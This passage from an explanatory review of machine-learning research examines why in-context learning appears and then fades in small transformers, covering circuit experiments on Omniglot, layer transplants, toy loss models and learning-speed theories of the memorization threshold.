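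Eight small heads have to store links for 12,800 classes, and Singh and colleagues suggest that they do so in superposition, meaning that many links overlap in the same few directions. The heads had nearly identical attention patterns on average but often differed on individual sequences. Sharpening one head's attention improved its accuracy when it was the only one active, but often reduced accuracy when all eight were active. This suggests that the heads depend on one another's imperfections, unlike the induction heads in the 2024 study, whose contributions added up. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

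CIWL needs only one attention layer. Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer network on the same data, and it learned CIWL as well as the two-layer network did, without ever showing in-context learning. However, when they cut the connections between the two-layer network's layers one at a time, they found that this network relied heavily on its first layer.

An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector, computed at its own position, with a key vector at each position it could read from. What it then moves is a third vector, the value. All three can include information that the first layer has added. (The query vector is a step in the head's calculation, whereas the query in the task is the final drawing.)

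| First-layer output removed from | Accuracy on the CIWL test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| The network's final output | 98.5% |
| The second layer's query vectors | 95.4% |
| The second layer's values | 59.3% |
| The second layer's keys | 57.5% |

Without first-layer input to the keys or the values, accuracy fell most of the way to the 50% chance level. The task doesn't require this input, since the one-layer network manages without it. But an induction circuit does, because its second head matches the query against information that the first head has copied. This similarity led the researchers to ask whether the hybrid was using parts of the earlier in-context solution.

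### Swapping layers between stages of training

They tested this by combining layers saved at different stages of the same run. First they paired the second layer and output weights from the end of training with the first layer from each earlier stage. Apart from the initial flat period, the combined networks scored almost the same on every test as the original network had at that stage. The final second layer therefore still supported in-context learning when it received input from an early first layer.

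They also did the reverse, combining the first layer from one stage with the second layer from later stages. The scores stayed where they had been when the first layer was saved. Changes in the first layer thus account for the move from in-context learning to CIWL, while the second layer changed little once it had formed.

During the in-context phase, some first-layer heads attended from each label to the drawing before it, as in the usual induction circuit. Later, heads attended from each label to itself. Singh and colleagues think these heads learn to turn each label into a typical vector for its class.

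In the sequence A 24, B 25, A ?, the first layer early in training copies the actual drawing of A to the position of 24. On this account, late in training it instead uses the label 24 to produce a vector resembling a typical A and writes that vector to the same position. In both cases, the second layer compares the query with the vector at that position and copies the label. The second layer doesn't need to change because both kinds of vector serve the same purpose.

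This would also explain the flip test. When the context pairs A with 25, the early first layer stores A's drawing at the position of 25, so the query matches that position. The late first layer ignores the neighbouring drawing and produces a typical B at the position of 25, so the query matches the position of 24. The researchers could not check directly that the first layer produces such typical vectors. They infer it mainly from the second layer remaining usable.

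### Slow learning when only the context can help

Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning was harder to learn when it was the only solution available, which suggests that the two solutions don't only compete. With fixed labels, the network learned from context quickly. When they trained the same network with labels reshuffled for every sequence, so that no stored link could help, its loss stayed on a long plateau. The slides for their conference talk mark the plateau at ln 2, the loss from guessing between the two labels in the context.

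One explanation comes from the 2024 clamping study, in which Singh and colleagues found that a plateau appears when at least two parts of an induction circuit must develop together. With fixed labels, learning the hybrid solution can start training the second layer to find and copy labels. In-context learning then needs little more than a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. With reshuffled labels, the network has to develop every part without this early training.

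To test whether the network lacked a suitable second layer, Singh and colleagues transplanted the second layer and output weights from the end of the standard run. They froze these weights and trained the rest of the network on reshuffled labels. In-context learning now appeared rapidly.

The transplanted weights came from a network that had gone through an in-context phase, so they might have kept something from it. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with weights that had never been part of an in-context solution. They trained a network only on sequences like those in the CIWL test, where the correct label is always next to the wrong character, and transplanted its second layer from different stages of training. Only weights taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training allowed a network to learn in context from reshuffled labels.

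The earlier weights had presumably not yet learned to find and copy labels, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the later ones had become too specialized for the hybrid. The results also support their concern about the first transplant experiment. Weights from the end of the standard run worked, while late weights from the CIWL-only run failed, so the earlier in-context phase probably did leave the second layer more reusable.

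These results are about how quickly one small network learns, and they don't show that in-context learning generally needs a hybrid solution to develop alongside it. Kapl and colleagues trained four larger transformer designs, and all of them learned in context from reshuffled labels without such help.

### When in-context learning no longer appears

Singh and colleagues also tested the competitive side. They took networks from different stages of the CIWL-only run and continued training them on the standard data, where copying from a matching drawing also works. Networks from early stages learned in context for a while and then returned to CIWL, while those from later stages used CIWL throughout.

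A fully formed hybrid thus prevents in-context learning from appearing, probably because it already answers the training sequences and leaves little error to correct. This may explain some of the 2022 results. With few classes, or little variation within each class, the network might store links so quickly that in-context learning has no time to develop. Consistent with this, the two-layer network never learned in context with 1,600 classes of five drawings each. It did so weakly with 20 drawings per class, and in-context learning dominated for a time only when there were more classes.

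Singh and colleagues ruled out another explanation for the early in-context phase, that the network must learn in context before it can reach CIWL. When they blocked in-context learning by preventing first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, CIWL still developed on nearly the same schedule. It therefore seems that CIWL speeds up in-context learning as it develops, but in-context learning does little to speed up CIWL.

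The second was that the random starting weights happened to contain most of an induction circuit. In the main run, three first-layer heads performed the previous-token step. The researchers restarted training from the same weights with those three heads switched off. In-context learning still appeared, only slightly later, because other heads performed that step instead. It also faded somewhat more slowly.

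### Three conditions for a temporary solution

Singh and colleagues borrow the word "coopetition" from game theory, where it describes competitors who also cooperate. Here the solutions share a second layer but need different things from the first. The researchers conclude that in-context learning appears temporarily when it meets three conditions:

- It is useful, because it lowers the loss on the training data.
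- It is on the way, because a network moving towards CIWL develops parts that in-context learning can also use.
- It is fast, because it can form before CIWL is complete.

The first condition follows from the design of the task, and the transplant experiments support the second. The evidence for the third is that in-context learning did not appear in networks where CIWL had already formed. These three conditions concern why in-context learning appears. Explaining why it later disappears requires two more conditions, that CIWL eventually reaches a lower loss and that the two solutions interfere with each other.

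### A loss function with two routes

To see whether these ingredients could produce the observed rise and fall, Singh and colleagues built a toy model. It has no sequences or attention, only four vectors, a, b, c and d, that gradient descent moves towards target values marked with a star. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu_1\right) \times \lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

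The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the others. A mechanism therefore works only when all three of its vectors are right, just as an induction circuit works only when all its parts work.

The first bracket contains the error of the in-context mechanism, which depends on a, b and c. The next factor is the error of CIWL, which depends on d, b and c. The shared terms b and c represent the second layer, which both mechanisms use, while a and d represent the two roles of the first layer. Because the two factors are multiplied, reducing either one lowers the loss.

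The constant μ₁ gives CIWL its eventual advantage. Even a perfect in-context mechanism leaves the first bracket at μ₁, so the loss can't reach zero until CIWL is perfect too. The last term penalizes having a and d at the same time, and α sets the strength of this competition.

Singh and colleagues set both constants to 0.1. They gave a, b and c 20 entries each and d 160, because longer vectors take longer to learn. The model averages errors over each vector's entries, so an entry of d gets roughly an eighth of the gradient that an entry of a gets for a similar error.

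A simplified version shows why the in-context mechanism can be learned and then lost. Replace each vector with a single number whose target is 1, and suppose that b and c have already reached their targets. The loss is then

$$\left((1-a)^2+\mu_1\right)(1-d)^2 + \alpha a^2d^2$$

| a (in-context) | d (CIWL) | Loss with μ₁ = 0.1 | Loss with μ₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
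| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Since a is learned faster, the model first moves to the second row, where the in-context mechanism is complete and most of the loss is gone. With μ₁ at 0.1, raising d to 0.5 then halves the remaining loss, from 0.1 to 0.05. As d grows, a becomes less useful and the competition term pushes a towards zero. The model can reach the last row without the loss ever rising, just as the training loss in the real networks kept falling while in-context learning faded.

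In the full toy model, the in-context mechanism rose and fell in this way for most of 12 random starting points, although some runs never left the initial plateau. This supports the theory only modestly, because Singh and colleagues built the shared parts, the competition, the difference in speed and the final advantage of CIWL into the model. The simulation shows that these features together are enough to produce fading, but other combinations might also produce it.

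The model also produced an effect that the researchers had not built in. After about 5,000 iterations, when the in-context mechanism was nearly complete, the CIWL mechanism briefly got worse before improving again. When the researchers looked again at the transformer's loss on the CIWL test, they found a similar brief worsening. They don't fully understand the cause, but suggest that competition from the newly formed in-context solution temporarily sets CIWL back.

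### Making in-context learning last

When μ₁ was zero, the toy model kept the in-context mechanism because CIWL offered no further gain. This suggested that real networks would keep in-context learning if it could reach as low a loss as CIWL. Singh and colleagues therefore looked for what put in-context learning at a disadvantage. They settled on the variation between drawings, because only in-context learning has to match the query to another drawing.

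This reasoning led to the experiment with identical drawings described earlier, which removed the variation but left CIWL as hard to learn as before. In the two-layer network, accuracy on the flip test rose to 100% and stayed there, which supports the prediction well for the small network. The 12-layer network also showed no decline, but confirming the prediction there would take longer runs.

Identical drawings also make in-context learning faster, so the experiment changed more than the final loss. But in the toy model, extra speed alone would not make in-context learning permanent while μ₁ stayed above zero. The fact that in-context learning lasted in the small network is therefore better evidence for the role of the final loss than a higher or earlier peak would have been.

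Bratulić and colleagues explain the benefit of exact copies by saying that they help the previous-token head to form. This could account for why in-context learning appears more readily, but not by itself for why it lasts. Both explanations could be right. Training with exact copies until in-context learning is established, then switching to different drawings, could distinguish them. In-context learning should persist after the switch if copies only help the circuit form, but begin to fade if it lasts because copies remove a permanent disadvantage.

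### Is CIWL the end state elsewhere?

CIWL is well established as the end state only for one small network trained on one kind of data. During that training, the correct label was always in the context, which CIWL requires. If some training sequences are non-bursty, CIWL can't answer them, so training favors developing pure in-weights learning as well. The high in-weights scores in the 2022 experiments, which included such sequences, suggest that this happens.

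The network's design also matters. In the two-layer, attention-only network, in-context learning appeared only when Singh and colleagues let the network learn its own position vectors. It did not appear with two standard alternatives, fixed wave patterns and rotary embeddings, although larger networks do learn in context with fixed wave patterns. Adding MLP blocks left the main results similar for 12,800 classes of 20 drawings each, but led to much more pure in-weights learning when there were few classes and few drawings.

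The evidence for the 12-layer networks is suggestive. In-weights scores improved when the correct label was in the context, which had already led Singh and colleagues to propose in 2023 that context might help stored information by narrowing down the possible outputs. But that result came from shorter runs, and they did not trace the circuit. *Softmax ≥ Linear*, which reports fading on another classification task, describes the usual end state as memorizing pairs in the weights, which could mean either CIWL or pure in-weights learning.

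A different task led to a different replacement for in-context learning. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with MLP blocks on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A network can predict the next state by counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which also works for new chains, or by inferring which training chain produced the sequence and recalling that chain's probabilities from its weights.

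With an intermediate number of chains, the networks first learned to count and later switched to recalling. The first layer stayed similar, attending to the previous state in both phases. The second layer began as an induction head, which attends to particular earlier positions, and later spread its attention widely over the sequence. This broad attention and the MLP blocks together build a representation of the chain, which the network uses to retrieve the stored probabilities.

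Like CIWL, this replacement combines stored information with the context, but it uses the context to identify which stored chain to use, whereas CIWL copies the label from the context. In the Markov task the second layer changed rather than the first, so fading does not always reuse the second layer. Gibson and colleagues also found that their recalling circuit needs MLP blocks, which the main network of the 2025 study lacked.

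Researchers also disagree about whether fading requires competition between circuits. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that a network is always moving towards the memorizing solution. Early in training, it has learned only a simplified version that happens to approximate the general solution. In-context learning then fades as the network fits the remaining detail. This fits the condition that in-context learning is on the way to the final solution, but treats in-context learning as unfinished memorization rather than a rival to memorization.

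The layer-swapping experiments show that the two-layer Omniglot network changed its mechanism, since its first-layer heads moved their attention from the drawings to the labels. They don't show that interference between the two roles caused the change. A direct test would be to give the network separate first-layer heads and directions for each role, so that it could keep both, and see whether in-context learning still fades.

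## Theory of learning speeds

Networks trained on more classes relied more on their context in nearly all of the experiments described so far. One possible reason is that a network's weights can store only a limited number of item-label pairs. Once the data contain more pairs than that, only copying labels from the context can lower the loss further. Another possible reason is that the network has room for every pair but takes longer to store more of them, which gives in-context learning time to form first.

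If capacity determines whether a network learns in context, larger networks should need more classes before they do, and networks of the same size should behave alike. If learning speed determines it, delaying copying or speeding up memorization should change the outcome, even if network size stays the same.

### A threshold in regression tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many training tasks a transformer needs before it can solve new ones. Each task was a linear regression problem with eight hidden coefficients. The transformer saw up to 16 examples of inputs and noisy outputs, and used them to predict further outputs. During training, the coefficients came from a fixed set of K tasks.

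Both strategies have a known best predictor. A network that has memorized the training tasks should average their coefficients, giving more weight to tasks that fit the examples well. A network that can handle any task should use ridge regression, a standard method that fits coefficients to the examples while keeping them small. The memorizing predictor has the lower training loss because every training sequence comes from one of the K tasks, but ridge regression is better on new tasks.

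With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the memorizing predictor, and with more tasks it moved gradually towards ridge regression. To locate a threshold, Raventós and colleagues gave the network more sequences per task. This moved the network further from ridge regression when there were between about 1,000 and 16,384 tasks, but closer to it when there were 32,768 or more. Above the threshold, more training on the old tasks therefore made the network better at new ones, although memorizing the old tasks would have given a lower loss.

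The evidence on capacity was mixed. A smaller network, with half as many layers and half the width, had a much lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Adding layers or width to the small network raised its threshold, as the capacity explanation predicts, but widening the larger network made no difference. The larger network also did better on new tasks than a memorizing predictor given blurred versions of the training coefficients, so it was doing more than storing the training tasks imprecisely.

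The small network's learning curves showed in-context learning fading on this task too. Below the threshold, the network approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. The time of this turning point grew roughly as K^0.47, where K is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the number of tasks nearly doubled it. Above the threshold, the network kept approaching ridge regression for as long as 2 million steps.

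*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a similar split. In its simplified model, the training loss falls regardless of the number of tasks, but the test loss rises with few tasks and falls with many. The paper draws a rough dividing line where the test loss is six times the training loss.

### A model with two adjustable strengths

Nguyen and Reddy tested the capacity explanation with their network of one attention layer and an MLP, on a task simple enough to analyze mathematically. The items were K random vectors of 63 numbers, each with a fixed label of −1 or +1. Each sequence contained N = 100 item-label pairs, followed by a query that exactly copied one of the items. Each item and its label formed a single token, so the network needed no previous-token head to connect them.

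With far fewer than 10,000 pairs, this network memorized the labels rather than learning in context, and with far more it did the reverse. Yet the MLP had enough capacity to memorize the pairs at the threshold. It has at least about 300,000 weights, and when Nguyen and Reddy trained it alone, it memorized up to 10,000 pairs almost perfectly.

To find out what else could set the threshold, they replaced the transformer with a simpler model, in which the MLP only memorizes, attention only copies, and the two contributions add up to a single logit:

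$$z = \phi(x_q) + w\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_j\,\ell_j, \qquad A_j = \frac{e^{\beta x_j\cdot x_q}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\beta x_k\cdot x_q}}$$

Here x_q is the query, φ is the MLP's output, ℓ_j is the label of item j, and A_j is the attention that item j receives. The model gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Attention has only two adjustable parameters. β sets how sharply attention concentrates on items that resemble the query, and w sets how strongly the copied label affects the answer.

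The vectors have a length of about 1 and are nearly at right angles to one another, so the product x_j·x_q is about 1 for the matching item and about 0 for the rest. The match therefore receives this share of attention:

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+N-1}$$

| β, with N = 100 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on the match | 1% | 7% | 60% | 97% |

At the start of training, w and β are close to zero. Attention is spread almost evenly over the 100 items and barely affects the answer.

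### How memorization slows copying

While attention has little influence, two terms describe its effect on the loss. The first is a benefit that comes from the matching item, which receives about e^β/N of the attention. The other labels cancel out on average, so attention pushes the logit towards the right label by about we^β/N. This helps more when the MLP is still wrong more often, so the benefit is c₁we^β/N, where c₁ is the probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label, averaged over all K pairs.

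The second term is a cost. In any one sequence, the other 99 labels don't cancel exactly, so attention also adds random noise to the logit, with a variance of about w²/N. This raises the average loss by c₁c₂w²/(2N), where c₂ is another quantity that depends only on the MLP. Together with the MLP's own loss, this gives

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLP}} - \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta}w - \frac{c_2w^2}{2}\right)$$

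Both c₁ and c₂ start near ½. As the MLP memorizes the labels, c₁ falls towards 0 and c₂ rises towards 1. Gradient descent changes w and β in proportion to the slope of the loss:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta}-c_2w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,we^{\beta}$$

If w and β both start at zero, only w grows at first, at the slow rate of c₁/N, or 0.005 for 100 items. Once w is positive, β starts to grow too, which increases e^β. This makes both variables grow faster, so a long flat period ends in a sudden jump. The circuit studies found the same pattern, but there it occurred because several parts of an induction head had to develop together.

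Memorization slows in-context learning through the factor c₁, which appears in both equations. Before the MLP has learned anything, c₁ is 0.5. Once the MLP gives the right label a probability of 90% on average, c₁ is 0.1, and growth is about a fifth as fast as it was originally for the same values of w and β. At 99%, growth is about 50 times slower than at the start. The MLP has this effect by removing the errors that attention would otherwise learn to correct, so it doesn't need to take capacity from attention or disturb it.

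Until copying has formed, the MLP memorizes at nearly the same pace as it would alone, because attention's contribution to the loss is divided by N.

### The race between copying and memorizing

The two equations also give an estimate of how long in-context learning takes to form. Near the start, the term c₂w is small enough to leave out. If w starts at zero and β at β₀, dividing one equation by the other gives w² ≈ 2(β − β₀). Substituting this into the equation for β and integrating gives the condition

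$$I_K(t) = 2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt' \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}$$

I_K(t) acts as an effective training time. If the MLP learns nothing, c₁ stays at ½ and I_K(t) equals t. Copying then forms at about 250 time units for N = 100 and β₀ = 0. The number of training steps in one unit depends on the learning rate. As the MLP memorizes, effective time increases more slowly than t and may stop increasing before it reaches 250.

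Suppose, for illustration, that c₁ decays exponentially from ½ with time constant τ. The total effective time is then τ. If τ is 240, in-context learning never forms. If τ is 260, it forms after about 865 units of time, and if τ is 500, after about 350. Only a narrow range of τ leads to late in-context learning, so most networks acquire it fairly early or not at all.

In this framework, if the MLP doesn't have enough capacity, c₁ never falls to zero, so effective time keeps increasing and in-context learning eventually forms. If the MLP has enough capacity, effective time can have a finite limit, I_K(∞), and the network learns in context only if copying forms before effective time reaches that limit. Nguyen and Reddy add that unequal class frequencies can have the same effect as insufficient capacity. At Zipf exponents up to 1, they expect rare pairs that the network has not memorized to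 dominate its loss, which would keep c₁ from shrinking fast enough for effective time to have a finite limit.

No existing theory told them how I_K(∞) depends on the number of equally common pairs, so they measured it by training the MLP alone on 500 to 50,000 pairs. The limit was finite throughout this range and followed a memorization scaling law:

$$I_K(\infty) \propto K^{\nu}, \qquad \nu \approx 0.7$$

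With ten times as many pairs, memorization takes about five times as much effective time. The threshold K* is the number of pairs at which this limit equals the time that copying needs:

$$K^* \propto N^{1/\nu}\,e^{-\beta_0/\nu}$$

Doubling the context length should raise the threshold about 2.7-fold, since 2^(1/0.7) ≈ 2.7. A longer context spreads the initial attention over more items, so copying takes longer to form, and memorization forms first unless it is slower too.

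### Tests in the full transformer

Nguyen and Reddy then measured the threshold at several context lengths in the transformer, where the MLP and attention are not forced to work separately. They found an exponent of 1.41, compared with the predicted 1.43. This is strong evidence that learning speed sets the threshold, because the prediction used measurements from an MLP trained without attention. A fixed limit on how many pairs the MLP can store would not explain why the threshold depends on context length.

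Another test compared about 250 networks that differed only in their random seeds. The formula has β₀ in an exponent, so a network that starts with β lower by 1 should take about 2.7 times as long to learn to copy and have a threshold about four times as high. When the networks were trained with 9,666 pairs, close to the threshold, in-context learning either formed early or did not form within about 450,000 iterations, with few cases in between. All the networks had the same number of weights, so capacity can't explain why some succeeded and others failed.

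When every step used new pairs, the networks could not memorize them, and the median time to learn in context grew in proportion to N, as predicted. A few networks took much longer than the rest. The same relationship with N held in a two-layer transformer.

The most surprising prediction was that balancing the labels in the context can hinder in-context learning. In ordinary sequences, the query's label is slightly more likely to be the more common of the two, because the query comes from one of the context's pairs. This makes w positive at the start. If every context contains exactly 50 labels of each kind, neither label is more common, and e^β in the benefit term becomes e^β − 1, which is zero at β = 0. The network can then drift towards a worse solution in which w and β are both negative. When Nguyen and Reddy balanced the labels this way, many more networks failed to learn in context,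 and the threshold was much higher.

They also predicted how the losses on the two kinds of test should be related once copying has formed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IWL}} \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ICL}}$$

An in-context loss of 0.01 implies an in-weights loss of 2.3, much worse than the 0.69 from guessing. When the context doesn't contain the query's item, attention still copies a label from the most similar item, and this label is wrong half the time. Runs in which in-context learning later faded matched the relationship closely, which supports the assumption that the two contributions are additive.

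These tests support the theory well for this task, but the task lacks much of what makes Omniglot difficult. Every match is exact, there are only two labels, and copying needs just one attention layer. The theory suggests why Omniglot networks need many classes before they learn in context, but it can't predict how many without a scaling law for those networks. Nguyen and Reddy also leave open whether capacity matters in other settings.

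### Does fading require a penalty on the weights?

The same model underlies the earlier account of fading, in which weight decay shrinks attention's contribution. Once copying has formed, β is large and nearly all attention goes to the match. With a penalty of strength λ on w, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L} \approx c_3e^{-w}+\frac{\lambda w^2}{2}, \qquad c_3=\left\langle e^{-\phi^+}\right\rangle$$

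Here φ⁺ is the MLP's logit in favour of the right label, and the brackets denote an average over the training pairs. The quantity c₃ starts near 1 and falls as the MLP memorizes. The factor e^(−w) makes memorization very slow, because copying already gives the right answers. If w is 5, the MLP's gradient is less than 1% of what it would be without copying.

The strength of copying settles where the benefit of increasing w balances the penalty:

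$$we^{w} = \frac{c_3}{\lambda}$$

| c₃, with λ = 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of copying (w) | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

In-context learning has mostly faded by the time c₃ is about as small as λ. Without a penalty, w keeps growing, but more and more slowly, and in-context learning lasts. In the transformer, heavier weight decay on attention made in-context learning fade sooner, but very heavy decay stopped it from forming.

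In-context learning faded without a penalty in the main 2023 runs, and apparently also in the small regression networks that Raventós and colleagues trained below the threshold. Whether fading needs a penalty probably depends on whether both solutions can reach the same loss. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, copying and memorizing can both bring the loss close to zero, so training doesn't favor memorizing unless a penalty counts against copying. In the regression task, memorizing reaches a lower final loss, and the same is probably true on Omniglot because the drawings vary.

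A small change to the model shows how imperfect matching could cause fading without a penalty. Suppose that attention copies the wrong label in a fraction ε of sequences. Once the MLP is confident, the loss is approximately

$$e^{-\phi}\left((1-\varepsilon)e^{-w}+\varepsilon e^{w}\right)$$

The best value of w is then ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε). With 1% errors this is 2.3, half the best value before the MLP has learned anything, and it doesn't increase with further training. But the MLP's logits can keep growing. If they also grow on unseen items, where their sign is arbitrary, they eventually outweigh the copied label, and accuracy on the in-context test falls to chance. This is only a calculation, but it suggests that the theory needs imperfect matching, but not necessarily a penalty, to explain the 2023 runs.

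In-context learning also faded when Gibson and colleagues used the same weight decay of 0.001 throughout their network, so fading doesn't require a heavier penalty on attention than on the MLP. Here too, the solution that replaced it had a lower training loss. They do not report runs without weight decay, so the penalty may still have contributed.

Weight decay favoured in-context learning in the regression task, as it did on Omniglot. Raventós and colleagues found that increasing weight decay lowered the number of tasks needed for ridge regression, although performance also got worse. The effect seems to depend on which solution the penalty makes harder to learn or maintain.

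### How much data memorization needs

In Nguyen and Reddy's task, seeing a pair once reveals its label completely, so memorization comes late only because gradient descent is slow. When the data are noisy, memorization might also come late because the network needs many examples to determine what there is to memorize.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate how many. Their data are the same as in the Balls and Urns task. Each of K topics is a fixed set of probabilities for V possible tokens, and each training document consists of T tokens drawn independently from a single topic. The specialized solution stores all the topics, works out which one produced the document, and uses its probabilities. The in-context solution only counts. After t tokens, it gives token a the probability

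$$\frac{\text{count of } a + 1}{t+V}$$

Counting works equally well for new topics. The specialized solution has to learn K(V − 1) separate probabilities, and even an ideal learner with n training documents has an average excess loss of about

$$\frac{K(V-1)}{2nT}$$

For 512 topics, a vocabulary of 32 tokens and documents of 128 tokens, the excess loss after n documents is 62/n. The learner needs about 620 documents to reduce it to 0.1 and 6,200 to reduce it to 0.01. Doubling the number of topics doubles the number of documents needed. Learning to count instead means finding a map from counts to probabilities. This map has V² entries, or 1,024 here, and the amount of data needed to learn it doesn't depend on the number of topics.

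More topics therefore widen the range of dataset sizes in which a network can count but can't yet specialize. One-layer transformers closely followed these predictions, which used no fitted parameters. Their loss on the training topics depended on the number of training tokens per topic parameter, and their ability to handle new topics appeared at the predicted amount of data and later disappeared.

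This supports the view that diversity delays memorization, though here memorization takes more data as well as more training steps. The theory also implies that any sufficiently flexible and well-trained network specializes once it has enough data. It doesn't cover networks that are too small to store all the topics.

### Two thresholds in one network

Gibson and colleagues found evidence that speed and capacity both matter, but at different levels of diversity. Their task used Markov chains with ten states each, and they varied the number of chains, K. All the networks first learned to predict from how often each state had occurred in the sequence, but what they learned next depended on K.

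| Number of chains | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | memorizes the chains without ever forming an induction head |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | forms an induction head, then memorizes the chains |
| Above about 7,000 | forms an induction head and keeps using it (extrapolated) |

The lower threshold behaves like the one in Nguyen and Reddy's theory. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorizing takes longer with more chains. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains, most either formed an induction head early or had not formed one after 50,000 iterations.

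Gibson and colleagues then changed the speed of each process separately. They first reduced the gradient on previous-token attention to a tenth of its normal size, without changing what the network computes from a given set of weights. This slowed the formation of the induction head and roughly doubled the lower threshold. Because the network was otherwise the same, this is direct evidence that speed sets the lower threshold. In another experiment, they gave the second MLP the identity of the chain that had produced each sequence. Memorization became faster, and the threshold rose about tenfold. This evidence is less direct, because the network no longer had to infer the chain, but it also supports an effect of speed on the threshold.

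The evidence for the upper threshold is less direct. As K increased, the time between when the induction head formed and the first clear sign of memorization grew rapidly, and the researchers extrapolated that it would become infinite at about 7,000 chains. They also estimated the threshold from the share of chains that the network eventually memorized, which began to fall above about 256 chains. A straight line through these results reached zero at about 5,000 chains.

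This division between speed and capacity is consistent with the network's size. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, so 94 chains have about 8,500, far fewer than the network's roughly 91,000 weights. For 7,000 chains the total is 630,000, nearly seven times the number of weights. This comparison can't predict the threshold, because the network can benefit from memorizing without storing every probability exactly, but it makes a capacity limit plausible.

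Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model of the memorizing circuit to find its bottleneck. One MLP turns pairs of neighbouring states into vectors, the model averages these into a single summary vector, and a second MLP uses the summary to retrieve the chain's probabilities. Adding a layer to the first MLP made little difference, but adding one to the second raised the upper threshold from about 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000. A larger summary vector also raised it. Storing and retrieving the probabilities therefore seems harder than recognizing the chain. But these runs lasted 400,000 iterations, so a circuit that needed more training could have appeared to lack capacity. The researchers call capacity only the likely cause.

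The two thresholds help to reconcile the earlier results. Nguyen and Reddy measured whether in-context learning forms at all, which corresponds to the lower threshold. Raventós and colleagues measured whether further training moves a network towards the memorizing solution or away from it, which is closer to the upper one. This would explain why seeds with equal capacity had different outcomes in one study, while the size of the small network mattered in the other. (The next section covers a Bayesian account of the regression threshold.)

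It is therefore fairly clear that greater diversity helps in-context learning form in these small networks by slowing memorization. Capacity may determine whether in-context learning lasts, but the gentler decline in wider networks on Omniglot is hard to explain this way, because extra width should make memorizing easier. The 2023 explanation for the effect of width was interference between the two solutions, which neither Nguyen and Reddy's equations nor the reduced model of the memorizing circuit includes.

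## Theory of which solution pays

Nguyen and Reddy explain the competition between copying and memorizing with equations for how fast each develops in one kind of network. Three other accounts leave out most of the detail of gradient descent and weigh how well each solution predicts against a penalty. The penalty is the error on each item in one account, the complexity of the whole solution in another, and the loss a network accumulates while learning the solution in the third.

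### Choosing by expected error

Bryan Chan and colleagues start from a model with two predictors and a gate. For a sequence x̃ that ends in the query x, the model's output is

$$f(\tilde{x}) = s(\tilde{x})\,g(x) + (1-s(\tilde{x}))\,h(\tilde{x})$$

The in-weights predictor g uses only the query and has a separate table entry for every item. The in-context predictor h averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to the labels of items that resemble the query. The gate s lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for every sequence. The best s is 1 for sequences where g has the lower expected error on new data, and 0 for the rest.

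An entry in the in-weights table improves only when its item is the query. If there are C possible labels and the item has been the query n times, its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most about

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln n}{n}$$

In-context loss depends instead on the context. If k of the L labels in it are wrong, then apart from small constants the loss can't fall below

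$$\frac{k}{k+(L-k)e^{2\sqrt{B}}}$$

where B limits how sharply the predictor can tell items apart. More training doesn't lower this floor, because the average always includes a little of the wrong labels, as with attention that is too soft.

Bryan Chan and colleagues plot these bounds for eight context labels, ten possible labels, B = 1 and 0.1% label noise. A rough calculation with the same values shows how much context quality matters.

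| Wrong labels among the eight | Lowest possible in-context loss | Appearances needed for a lower in-weights loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | about 1,900 |
| 3 | 0.08 | about 360 |
| 5 | 0.19 | about 120 |
| 7 | 0.49 | about 33 |

### Why common items go to the weights first

As a simpler example with invented numbers, suppose that the in-weights error on an item is 1/n after n appearances as the query, and that the in-context error is always 0.02. The weights become the better source after 50 appearances. With 12,800 classes and a Zipf exponent of 1, the class of rank r appears about N/(10r) times in N queries, so the weights are the better source for roughly the N/500 most common classes and the context is better for the rest.

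| Training queries | Classes answered from the weights | Share of queries answered from the context |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | ranks 1 to about 200 | 41% |
| 1 million | ranks 1 to about 2,000 | 19% |
| 10 million | all 12,800 | 0% |

If all the classes were equally common, each would reach 50 appearances after about 640,000 queries, and the network would switch from context to weights all at once. With the skewed frequencies, the most common class switches after about 500 queries and the rarest after 6.4 million. The network therefore uses both context and weights for most of this period, which would explain why an exponent of 1 allowed both abilities in the 2022 experiments and why in-context learning faded slowly in the 2023 ones.

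The real boundary on Omniglot must be well above 50 appearances. In the 2022 run with 12,800 equally common classes, the network still showed no in-weights learning after each class had been the query about 1,250 times.

### Can training find the right gate?

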